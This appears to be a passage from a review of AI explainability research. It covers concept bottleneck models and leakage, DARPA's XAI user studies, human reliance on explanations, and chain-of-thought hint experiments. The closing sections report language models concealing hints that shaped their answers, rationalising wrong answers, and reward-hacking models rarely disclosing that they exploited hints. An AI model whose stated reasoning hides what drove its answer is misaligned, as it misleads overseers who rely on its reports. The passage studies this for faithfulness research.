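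Tapli and colleagues put a nonlinear step inside *g*, so that the two functions no longer collapse into one and the choice of concepts affects accuracy. They also propose checking a concept list before training by measuring whether each picture activates a few concepts strongly or many weakly. A simple test for any of these models is to replace a relevant concept list with an irrelevant one, which should lower accuracy.

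Similar models exist for text. *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) describes Text Bottleneck Models, which classify a passage using concepts in ordinary language, often ones that a language model proposed. Concept Bottleneck LLMs use concept scores to classify text or control what a larger language model writes, and concept layers add a readable step to an existing language model. Gated concept adapters learn their own concepts at several layers of a network, so they don't need a list of concepts, but someone then has to work out what each learned concept means.

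### Leakage

Concept scores can carry information that their names don't cover, and *f* can use it. Researchers call this leakage. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated it with handwritten digits. Their model had two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and had to classify each digit as odd or even. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help with the task. Without leakage, the model should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

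This happened even though *g* had finished learning the concepts before the odd-or-even task began. Its scores were probabilities, and they varied slightly from one picture to the next. The score for "is a 4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main way in which the pictures differed. If one digit scored 0.001 and another 0.004, a reader would take both as "no", but *f* could use the difference to tell them apart.

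The symptom-scoring version of the reflux model could fail in the same way. Suppose it scores heartburn at 0.8 for the message without the patient's remark and 0.9 with it. A doctor would read both scores as "heartburn present", but *f* might answer reflux only at 0.9. The explanation would then name heartburn, even though the remark had changed the answer.

Leakage gets worse if the list lacks a concept that the answer depends on. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues made the right answer "yes" whenever at least two of three conditions held, but gave the model labels for only two of them. They measured the chance that a model scores a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. A network that used the true values of the two labelled conditions reached 0.875, while the concept model reached 0.999 because its scores for those two conditions also carried information about the third.

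A leaky model is also risky to correct. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. If the aggressiveness score also carries clues about the spread, a doctor who corrects that score may erase those clues and change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the tumour's appearance.

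### Measuring leakage and trying to stop it

Accuracy alone doesn't reveal the problem. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of simple three-dimensional shapes that both scored 100% on concepts and answers. When they replaced every predicted concept with its true value, one model lost no accuracy, while the other scored 67 percentage points below what an *f* trained on true concepts could achieve.

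They therefore measure leakage with mutual information, *I*, which is the amount that knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The concepts-task leakage of concept *i* is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [ *I*(*ĉᵢ*, *y*) − *I*(*cᵢ*, *y*) ] / *H*(*y*))

where *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about the right answer before anything else is known. A score of 0.1 means that the predicted concept removes a further tenth of that uncertainty compared with the true concept. A second score, interconcept leakage, measures how much more two predicted concepts reveal about each other than their true values do.

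Across eight datasets or dataset variants, the concepts-task score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy that models lost when given the true concepts. However, a low score doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for a design called ECBM, which turned out to predict its answers from the image without using its concepts.

Researchers have tried several remedies, and each has limits:

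- Raising *λ* reduces leakage but doesn't eliminate it, and training often fails when *λ* goes above about 10.
- Spare scores without names could hold whatever the list leaves out. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the named scores still carried some of the missing information.
- Removing the correlation between concepts doesn't make them independent. In the same researchers' tests, it was still possible to predict one concept from the representation of another.
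- Rounding every concept to 0 or 1 discards the informative decimals. Together with independent training, this brought both leakage scores close to zero in the tests by Parisini and colleagues.

Rounding looks like the best of these remedies, but it can't fix a badly chosen list of concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together carry a lot of information about a picture. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats rounding as an improvised form of the information bottleneck, a more general principle that a representation should keep all the information about its target and nothing else.

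### Whether built-in explanations cost accuracy

On x-rays, the joint and sequential models of Koh and colleagues did better than the ordinary network, although many researchers expect a model to lose accuracy when it has to reason through concepts. A sequential model trained on about a quarter of the data matched the ordinary network. Concepts also helped when the researchers gave each bird species its own kind of background in training and changed the backgrounds in the test. The ordinary network then misidentified 62.7% of birds, compared with 48.2% for the joint model.

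The x-rays were a favourable case, because radiologists use those same ten concepts to assign the grade. With the birds in their usual surroundings, even the best concept model made more mistakes than the ordinary network. Accuracy can fall much further when the list of concepts is incomplete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) tested bird models with only 22 concepts. A model with almost no leakage was 47.6% accurate, while one with 500 additional unnamed scores reached 73.3%.

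Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that some leakage is benign. Real concept lists are usually incomplete, and users will not accept a model that is wrong half the time. Leaky models can become impossible to correct, but this one was trained with an extra penalty for wrong answers given after the true concepts had replaced the predicted ones, and corrections worked well. On average, 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted scores for each species were also in the non-leaky model's top five, about the same overlap as between two non-leaky models.

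This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts sensibly, but weaker evidence that the concepts explain its answers. The leaky model was right on at least a quarter of the photographs that the other model got wrong, and most of that gain presumably came from the 500 unnamed scores. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the explanations are partial, but replies that a non-leaky model's explanations would be no more complete, since they would cover the same 22 concepts. However, a non-leaky model's answer at least follows from the concepts shown. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) takes a middle position, in which extra information about the answer can be useful if it is well controlled, but a concept should never carry information about another concept.

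Parisini and colleagues make a similar objection to concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score. These models often match the accuracy of ordinary networks but, in their view, do so by giving up interpretability. Tapli and colleagues try to avoid choosing between the two by training *f* to imitate the outputs of an ordinary classifier, which narrows the accuracy gap without adding unnamed scores. The amount of accuracy lost therefore depends mainly on the list of concepts. If the concepts nearly determine the answer, as with the x-rays, there may be no loss. Otherwise, a model can recover the lost accuracy only by using information that the explanation omits or by making better use of the listed concepts.

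### Other explanations that take part in the computation

*A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) places concept models in a larger group of networks that produce an explanation along with each prediction. The others explain their predictions through scores for the input, simple mathematical functions, comparisons with stored examples, or logical rules. Ji, Sun and colleagues warn that a part of the network designed to represent an input's contribution may not do so unless training constrains it.

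One way to constrain a text classifier is to hide most of the text from it. In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), Lei and colleagues trained a generator to choose a few words from a review and an encoder to predict the rating from those words alone. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) explains that the generator and encoder learn together, with a loss that favours short selections and accurate predictions. Nobody has to mark the important words in the training data.

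Lei and colleagues tested this on beer reviews that rate features such as look and smell separately. Up to 96% of the selected words fell within passages that people had marked as relevant, compared with 81% for a network that used attention weights. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) lists the results for three features. The figure ranged from 80% to 96%, and the selections covered 7 to 14% of the words.

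These figures measure agreement with people, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. The argument for faithfulness rests on the encoder seeing only the selected words. But the generator reads the whole review, so its choice of words can leak the answer, much as concept scores do. It could select "the" from every good review and "a" from every bad one, and the encoder would predict perfectly from words that don't explain the answer. *Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2021) adds a useful second requirement, that the words left out should not be enough to predict the right answer. Selecting only "the" or "a" would fail this test because the praise or criticism would still be in the remaining text.

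Self-explaining neural networks, which Alvarez Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, work more like a linear model whose weights change with the input. Ji and colleagues give the general form as

*f*(*x*) = Σ *αᵢ*(*x*) *xᵢ* + *φ*₀

Here each *xᵢ* is a feature that the network has extracted, *αᵢ*(*x*) is the weight it computes for that feature on this input, and *φ*₀ is a constant. The weights are the explanation, but almost any function fits this form, so the form alone does little to guarantee that they show how the output responds to each feature. For example, a network that computes *x*² could have a weight of *x*. At *x* = 3 the weight would be 3 but the output would change at a rate of 6, so the weight would understate the effect of a small change by half. Training therefore pushes the weights towards the gradient, which makes the network behave almost linearly around each input.

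The features still have no names. Koh and colleagues used a linear model to predict the x-ray concepts from such a network's features and got an error of 0.68, compared with about 0.53 for concept bottleneck models. If doctors already know which concepts they want, it is better to train on them directly.

Causal Self-Talk applies the idea to agents, which take a series of actions and carry a memory from one step to the next. Roy, Kim and Rabinowitz (2022) trained agents in a simulated three-dimensional world to send messages to themselves across time. Each message describes something about the agent's internal state in terms people can understand, and the agent learns to use it when choosing later actions. If the agent reports that the object it is looking for is in the left-hand room, an experimenter can change "left" to "right" in the message and see whether the agent goes to the other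 room. Experimenters can also use the same edit to steer the agent.

This is the same kind of test as correcting a sparrow's stripes, and it has a similar weakness. If an agent obeys an edited message, that shows the message can control its behaviour. But if the agent can normally use its memory too, it may have gone left for a reason that the original message didn't mention.

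## DARPA's explainable AI program and what explanations did for users

Editing a concept or a message can show that an explanation controls a model, but not that it helps users. In May 2017, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, began funding a four-year program that tested explanations on people. In its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), DARPA asked for systems that users could "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage". The intended users depend on a system's output but didn't build the system. Examples in the call include an intelligence analyst who needs to know why a program recommends some activity for further investigation, and a test operator who has to decide how to use a new autonomous system in future missions.

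DARPA expected the most accurate models, such as deep neural networks, to be the hardest to explain. It suggested changing the networks so that they learn more recognisable features, using other models with a more readable structure, or experimenting on a finished model to build a simple approximation of it, with LIME as its example of the last approach. DARPA's graph of the trade-off between accuracy and explainability was notional, and the x-ray models of Koh and colleagues were later an exception to the trade-off.

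### The teams and their tasks

Eleven teams built systems, according to *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019). A twelfth team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory was the government's evaluator.

The teams worked on two kinds of task. In data analysis, a system searches a large collection of video, pictures and text for events of interest, such as two trucks being loaded, and an analyst decides which results to report. In autonomy, a system controls, for example, a simulated drone, and an operator reviews its behaviour after a mission and decides which tasks to give it next time. Five teams worked only on data analysis, three only on autonomy and three on both.

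The teams in DARPA's program produced many kinds of explanation. Raytheon BBN matched parts of a neural network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so its system could give these as reasons for identifying a bicycle. Rutgers University chose the training examples that would best teach a user why the model had produced an answer. Texas A&M University trained simple models to imitate complicated ones. The research company PARC divided a drone's flight path into segments that its system could explain one at a time.

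For the first 18 months, each team chose its own test problems. DARPA planned to use the same test problems for every team in the remaining 30 months, since teams might otherwise choose problems that suited their methods.

### How the program measured an explanation

IHMC's model of the process starts with a user who receives an explanation and revises their mental model, which is what they believe about how the system works. A better mental model should help the user do the task, and their first impression of the system, whether trust or mistrust, should give way to trust that matches its abilities. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, lists ways to measure each part:

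- Satisfaction: users rate how clear and useful the explanation is.
- Mental model: users predict what the system will do and assess its strengths and weaknesses.
- Task performance: the evaluator checks whether the explanation improves users' decisions.
- Trust: the evaluator checks whether users trust the system in the right situations.

Teams could earn extra credit if users were also able to find and correct the system's errors.

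The prediction test for mental models is a form of simulatability. The program measured it separately from satisfaction, which matters because ratings did not predict it in Hase and Bansal's experiment. Task performance can also have several parts. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review that describes DARPA's framework, gives the example of a drone that is slower because it has to interact with its user but is more likely to succeed.

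Gunning and Aha describe four conditions for the experiments. Some people would use the new system with full explanations, partial explanations or none, and others would use a leading system that could not explain its outputs. The fourth condition is important because a team might have made its model less accurate in order to explain it, and comparing the new system with and without explanations would not show that loss of accuracy.

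### What the user studies found

Turek, who presented the program's results for DARPA, reported in slides from July 2021 that about 12,700 people had participated. About 10,800 of them worked through a study unsupervised, for example on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and researchers guided the other 1,900 in person or by video call.

Participants preferred systems that gave explanations with their decisions. Explanations improved participants' performance only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and the effort of interpreting an explanation could make it worse. Explanations helped more when the system was wrong and were particularly valuable in unusual cases. Bogani and colleagues' later email experiment gave a similar result.

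Turek lists these findings without effect sizes and cites a report on the program's first phase, when the teams were still choosing their own problems. The findings are therefore better evidence that explanations can help than of how much they usually help.

One of the studies shows why users may need more than a good mental model of a system. Rutgers and GE Healthcare built a system that checks medical images for a collapsed lung and explains its answer by showing similar and contrasting cases. Radiologists predicted the system's answer more accurately than they predicted whether the patient had the condition. That is a good result for simulatability, but a radiologist who can predict the system's answer still has to judge whether it is correct.

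Turek also reports on systems that take advice. A team at the University of California, Berkeley let people give a self-driving system written rules, which added knowledge the system had failed to learn. This raised trust significantly more than explanations alone did, and the slides report that it also made the driving safer. The safety result matters more, because people can trust a system that isn't safe.

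Some explanation methods improved the models without any user reading an explanation. A Berkeley technique called Guided Zoom compares the part of a picture that a classifier used with the evidence it used for the same class in training, and changes the answer if they don't match. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on photographs of birds and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft.

### Agents with no reasons to explain

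*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) describes what went wrong for the team led by the company Charles River Analytics. The team first used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play Amidar, an Atari game in which the player has to cover a board while avoiding enemies. They trained it until it regularly finished most or all of the first level. The agent seemed to play cleverly, sometimes moving towards an enemy and turning onto a side path at the last moment.

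The team wanted explanations they could check with counterfactuals, for example that the agent turned west to avoid an enemy and would have gone straight if the enemy had not been there. But when they changed the situation, the agent didn't respond consistently. After a lot of debugging, they began to suspect that the problem was in the agent instead of their explanation method. They removed enemies, marked parts of the board as already visited and moved the player to other places, and each time the agent's score collapsed. The agent had memorised good moves for the situations it usually met, without learning a general rule about enemies.

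Druce and colleagues compare the agent to an actor who storms out of a room because it is in the script. An explanation that mentioned avoiding the enemy would have been plausible but false. The team still learned something important about the agent from the experiment that they had not learned from watching it play. More varied training reduced the problem in another game, CoinRun. After training on 10,000 versions, one algorithm coped with 90% of new versions and the type of algorithm used for Amidar coped with 80%.

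The team then moved to the strategy game StarCraft II. Their first scenario was too complicated because the agent needed so many strategies that participants without a background in AI could not learn about them in the hour available.

In a simpler version, two groups of five marines defended a base, and the player could let an agent control one group. The researchers deliberately made the agent play badly in about a third of the attacks. One rule made it fail whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants played alone, then with the agent, and then with the agent again after studying explanations of its past moves.

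The explanations improved participants' mental models and scores, and the researchers found no evidence of a significant improvement without explanations. Participants got better at choosing when to use the agent, and many learned to work around its faults, for instance by using their own marines to draw enemies out of the bottom left.

This is one of the program's clearest successes, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers had planted simple rules that caused the failures, and participants had a guided tutorial in which they read explanations aloud and discussed them. Even so, wrong ideas about the agent were hard to change. One participant thought it was "scared of the big enemies". Others understood a faithful explanation but rejected it as implausible because no human player would fail in that way.

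### Appropriate reliance

The StarCraft players did better because they used the agent in the right situations, which is different from using it more. Appropriate reliance means following a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Overreliance is following it when it is wrong, and underreliance is overruling it when it is right. Trust is an attitude towards the system, while reliance is what the user does with its advice.

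Suppose a doctor uses the reflux model for 100 patients who each have either acid reflux or angina, and the model is right about 70 of them. At first it gives only a diagnosis. Later it adds a reason, always a typical symptom of the illness it diagnosed. The reason sounds equally good whether or not the diagnosis is right, so the doctor trusts the model more in both cases.

| | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis and reason |
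|---|---|---|
| Model right, doctor follows | 56 | 63 |
| Model right, doctor overrules | 14 | 7 |
| Model wrong, doctor follows | 12 | 19 |
| Model wrong, doctor overrules | 18 | 11 |
| Diagnoses followed | 68 | 82 |
| Correct final diagnoses | 74 | 74 |

The doctor now follows 14 more of the model's diagnoses. Seven of them are right and seven are wrong, so the number of correct final diagnoses stays at 74. A survey of the doctor's trust or a count of how often the doctor agreed with the model would make the explanation look like a success.

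In general, when there are two possible answers, the accuracy of the person and the system together is

*ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *w*)

where *a* is the system's accuracy, *r* is how often the person follows it when it is right, and *w* is how often they follow it when it is wrong. In the example, *r* rises by 10 percentage points, from 80% to 90%, and *w* rises by 23 points, from 40% to 63%. The larger rise in *w* only cancels the smaller rise in *r* because the model is right more often than it is wrong. If both rates had risen by 10 points, joint accuracy would have improved by 4 points, although the doctor would have become no better at telling good advice from bad. With a model that was right half the time, it would not have improved at all.

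Researchers studying reliance therefore have to report *r* and *w* separately and show people some wrong advice. They also need a group that sees the system's advice without explanations, or they can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of the advice.

### People deciding with and without explanations

Studies that make such comparisons disagree. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts work by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in which explanations seemed to help people use AI support more efficiently, with work by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which some types of explanation increased overreliance. A meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues (2022) found that explanations based on features or rules often don't help people make better decisions than they do with the system's prediction alone.

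The type of explanation may account for some of the disagreement. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) summarises two experiments by Chen and colleagues, one on tables of personal data and one on text. In both, people did best when they saw similar cases next to the system's advice. With the tables, people who saw the advice and the features that mattered most to it did worse than people who had no advice. A similar case gives users new evidence to compare with the case they have to decide, while a highlighted feature only draws attention to information they already had.

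JKU VDS Lab's *Reflections on a Transdisciplinary Study on XAI and Trust* presents three studies, one of them at a science and art festival, in which people used an AI system to decide whether mushrooms were safe to eat. Visual explanations led to more appropriate trust and more correct decisions. This result differs from those on tabular data, perhaps because an amateur can look again at the part of a mushroom that the explanation points to.

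### Explanations written by language models

Martens and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn SHAP scores and counterfactual explanations into stories. General users found these more convincing than the original explanations in 93% and 90% of cases, respectively. The SHAP stories also tended to improve users' understanding of the model greatly, but they did not change how often users' decisions agreed with it.

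*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such prose leads to better decisions. Each of the 320 participants judged 20 test cases. Half judged whether a student would pass a course, and the other half judged whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 67 to 76% of the time. One group on each task saw no explanation, while the others saw one in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

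Explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (*p* = 0.44), although the researchers had predicted that persuasive ones would reduce it. However, people followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with the prediction alone (*p* = 0.03). The increase for persuasive explanations fell just short of significance, and extremely persuasive ones seemed to put some people off.

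The researchers then analyzed right and wrong predictions separately. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, especially when they saw no explanation, so they had some ability to judge the advice. With explanations, they followed both kinds more often, and the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. This resembles the doctor's case, although the analysis was exploratory. The study also doesn't rule out a small benefit. If a model is right 70% of the time and people follow both kinds of prediction 5 percentage points more often, joint accuracy rises by only 2 points, which an experiment of this size could easily miss.

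GPT-4o's explanations relied on facts that participants could already see in the table. The StarCraft explanations showed people the situations in which the agent would fail, which they could not easily have found for themselves. An argument for one answer does not show when a system will fail, and a capable language model can produce about as good an argument for a wrong answer as for a right one.

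GPT-4o is now an old model. Marusich and colleagues generated explanations with newer models and found the text similar enough that they don't expect very different results, but they haven't tested these explanations on people. More accurate predictions would also change the effect of relying on a model. If a model is right 95% of the time, following it more often will usually improve people's accuracy, but the remaining mistakes will be harder to catch.

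Overconfidence may be part of the problem, since Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that people given a language model's explanations tended to overestimate its accuracy. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) summarizes earlier findings that explanations can increase reliance on language models, while statements of uncertainty can reduce it. Lower reliance is an improvement only if the answers people stop following are mostly wrong. In experiments by Bo and colleagues (2025), a permanent disclaimer tended to make reliance more appropriate, while other measures reduced overreliance but made decisions slower.

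A more specific approach is to explain the uncertainty itself. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compares two kinds of explanation for people checking facts. One describes how the evidence supports the model's verdict, and the other describes how it makes the model uncertain. For the reflux model, the second kind might include the pain on the stairs.

### Are explanations generated and then ignored?

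Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that people often generate explanations and discard them without acting on them. They blame the field for developing methods before deciding what the explanations are for, and want researchers to prioritize definitions, evaluation and practical use. They criticize methods presented as useful to people, but exempt research that studies how models work internally for scientific reasons.

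The researchers first used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three large machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study and 11% formally defined what they were trying to achieve. The researchers checked 25 of the answers by hand and agreed with 88%, so the percentages are approximate. They also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

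They then surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. The most common reason for choosing a method was that it was easy to implement or well documented (52.9%), and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it. Of the respondents, 44.1% did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and 38.2% had trouble fitting explanations into their work. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it.

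This is good evidence of weak evaluation, but neither source measures how often people ignore explanations. The survey gives some evidence that people don't ignore them, since about 76% of respondents said explanations had helped them moderately or significantly. Moshkovitz and colleagues caution that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part, and that earlier research found practitioners who were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood. Both doubts are reasonable, and only a study of what people do with explanations could settle them.

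The best reply to their position is that deep learning researchers found methods that worked long before they had a theory of why, and explainability could develop in the same way. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider this unlikely because deep learning had a clear measure of progress, which was whether a new network made better predictions. Researchers can't tell as easily whether a new explanation is better.

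That answer is convincing for methods that researchers judge only by a faithfulness score, since different tests of faithfulness can disagree. It is weaker where an explanation has a specific purpose. The players' scores gave the StarCraft study a clear measure of progress that didn't depend on a general definition of explanation. Researchers could try many methods without much theory and keep those that improve people's decisions, provided they ran the user studies. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want more of these studies, and suggest automated scores as a cheaper complement once experiments have shown that the scores predict how well people do a particular task.

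*Beyond Proxy Metrics* tried another way to save money, by replacing the human participants with AI models that can read text and pictures. It repeated Chen and colleagues' two experiments with these models. On the text task, the models were already so accurate without advice that an explanation had little room to help.

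## Hint experiments on chain-of-thought explanations

The experiments with GPT-4o measured how its written explanations affected people's decisions, not whether the explanations were faithful. To test faithfulness, researchers often add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its chain of thought mentions the hint. Most of the evidence that chains of thought can be unfaithful comes from such experiments.

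### Models trained on human explanations

Before chains of thought became common, researchers trained models on explanations that people had written. For *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) asked more than 6,300 online workers to explain the labels in an existing collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. Each label states whether one sentence implies the other, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the first sentence, and an adult walks away empty-handed in the second. The right label is "contradiction", and the worker explained that someone holding a stick is using their hands.

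The researchers trained a network to predict the label and then write an explanation for it. Training made this sum as small as possible:

*α* × label error + (1 − *α*) × explanation error

The explanation error is high when the network gives a low probability to the words the worker wrote. With *α* at 0.6, the network labelled 83.96% of test pairs correctly, about the same as a network that gave no explanations (84.01%). The researchers marked its explanations for 80 correctly labelled pairs and judged only 34.68% correct.

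As Lyu and colleagues noted, training on human explanations directly rewards only plausibility, and the network may have chosen its label for a bad reason. In this collection, "sleeping" appears mostly in contradictions, and a network that reads only the second sentence of each pair can predict 67% of the labels. Suppose a network that reads both sentences answers "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping". It can still reduce its explanation error by giving a good argument that it didn't use, such as that nobody can walk and sleep at the same time, because a worker would write something similar.

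Camburu and colleagues also tried a design in which one network wrote an explanation and another predicted the label from that explanation alone. The best version labelled slightly fewer pairs correctly (81.71%), but 64.27% of its explanations were correct. The explanation now determined the label, much as concept scores do in a bottleneck model. However, a reader can usually tell which label an explanation was written to support, so the first network could still have selected "contradiction" because of the word "sleeping" and then generated an explanation to match.

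Like the explanations in Camburu and colleagues' design, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can be a justification for a conclusion the model has already reached. It constrains the answer even less than those explanations do, because the model can still see the question when it answers.

### How the experiment works

A typical hint experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
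2. Ask the question again with a hint in the prompt that points to another option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B."
3. Keep the cases where the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Count how many chains of thought in those cases acknowledge the hint.

The disclosure rate is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges the hint. Suppose a researcher asks 100 questions, 40 answers switch to the hinted option, and 10 of those 40 chains acknowledge the hint. The disclosure rate is 10/40, or 25%. The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint had no visible effect on them. The rate therefore doesn't show how often hints change the model's answers. If only 4 answers had switched and one chain had acknowledged the hint, the rate would also be 25%.

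Some of the 40 answers might have changed without a hint, since a model can answer the same question differently on another run. A chain that doesn't mention the hint is not at fault if the hint had no effect. The number of chance switches can be estimated from the options that the hint didn't favour. Suppose each question has four options, and 8 answers moved to one of the two that were neither the original answer nor the hinted one. That is about 4 answers per option, so about 4 answers probably switched to the hinted option by chance too. This leaves 36 switches that the hint caused, and the corrected rate is 10/36, or 28%.

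The correction matters more when few answers switch. If only 8 answers had moved to the hinted option and 2 of their chains of thought had acknowledged the hint, removing 4 chance switches would raise the acknowledgment rate from 25% to 50%. The estimate is rough because some answers that moved to the hinted option may have moved to a different one without the hint. Asking each question twice without a hint measures chance switches more directly.

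### Hiding a pattern and altering the reasoning

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) used a pattern instead of an explicit hint. They reordered the options in a prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The chains of thought never mentioned the pattern, but gave detailed reasons for the wrong answers.

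In the same year, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, left the question alone and changed the chain of thought. They used a model with 175 billion weights and eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and tried four changes:

- They cut the chain short and asked for an answer immediately.
- They put a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
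- They replaced the whole chain with rows of dots.
- They had a language model reword part of the chain.

In one question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those people own at least four. In its original chain of thought, the model multiplied the two figures and correctly got 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in that chain, the model calculated 6%, found that this was not one of the options, and chose 4.67%. It had evidently used the figures written in the chain.

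The effect of the chain of thought varied by task. It changed the model's answer to more than 60% of algebra problems, but to fewer than 10% of questions in three sets on school science. Without a chain, the model got 28% of the algebra problems and 82 to 96% of the science questions right, so it needed the written steps much more for algebra.

Replacing the chain of thought with dots worked no better than leaving it out, which suggests the benefit came from the content of the text and not just the extra computation. Rewording the chain barely changed accuracy, so the benefit didn't depend on the exact words.

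The researchers also compared models of different sizes. On seven of the eight tasks, the chain changed the answer less often for the largest model than for one with 13 billion weights. Larger models also relied less on their written steps for addition, especially for easy sums. A more capable model may need the steps less. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) pointed out that the result came from a single family of models and might not hold for others.

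An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model ignored a step. Barez and colleagues give the example of a model that still answers 12 for the square root of 144 after researchers delete "144 = 12 × 12" from its chain. The model may have several ways to reach 12 and can use another if one is missing. A changed answer is better evidence that the model used the text, but the text can still leave out other influences on the answer. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) describes a more recent approach that corrupts individual steps and examines the model's activations to distinguish a real breakdown in reasoning from a superficial change in the answer.

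### Hint experiments on reasoning models

Reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to write a long chain of thought before they answer. This could make their chains more faithful, because training favours text that helps the model reach the right answer. Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with six types of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that they found disclosure rates for hints of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. More reinforcement learning with rewards based on the final answer brought modest gains that soon levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for rewards disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

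Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem whose prompt included the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out several steps, found a cosine of 0.8, noted that 4/5 is 0.8 and concluded that the result was 4. The last step makes no mathematical sense, but it let the model reach the hinted answer.

Reasoning models may still disclose more than ordinary ones. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, which did not have the same training in reasoning, mentioned them 7% of the time. The rate depends heavily on the experiment, however, as Chen and colleagues measured 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

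Young repeated the experiment on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. The models answered 498 questions, 300 on a broad range of exam subjects and 198 on graduate-level science. Each hint pointed to a wrong option. The table shows the results for the five hints that added text to the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint.

| Hint | What the prompt contained | Answers switched | Disclosure rate |
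|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A claim that the model had chosen this option before | 650 | 35.5% |
| Sycophancy | A Stanford professor's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Metadata | A tag that gave this option as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| Grader | A claim that the automatic grader expected this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Unethical | An answer from unauthorised access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

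The overall rate was 69.7%, with individual models ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models were not consistently better. Young divides by all switched answers, including any that switched by chance, so these rates may be slightly too low.

These results don't show that reasoning models have become more faithful since Chen and colleagues' study. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's experiment, almost twice its earlier rate. Young suggests that his more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and updates to the model could explain the difference. The newer DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 15 percentage points higher than DeepSeek-R1 under the same conditions, which is a fairer comparison. Young also didn't test the closed models from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI.

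Models were more likely to disclose a hint when it was information they weren't supposed to have than when it was an opinion or a reminder of an earlier answer. Young cites a similar result from Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Models may be most likely to leave out influences that seem ordinary. That would be a problem for the reflux model, since a patient's guess is an ordinary part of a medical conversation.

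### Mentioning a hint and admitting its influence

Young's rates also depend on the judge. A second method searched each chain of thought for phrases such as "the professor said" and sent unclear cases to a panel of three language models. This method gave an overall rate of 82.6%, compared with 69.7% with Claude as the judge. For hints that gave a professor's opinion, the two rates were 97.3% and 53.9%.

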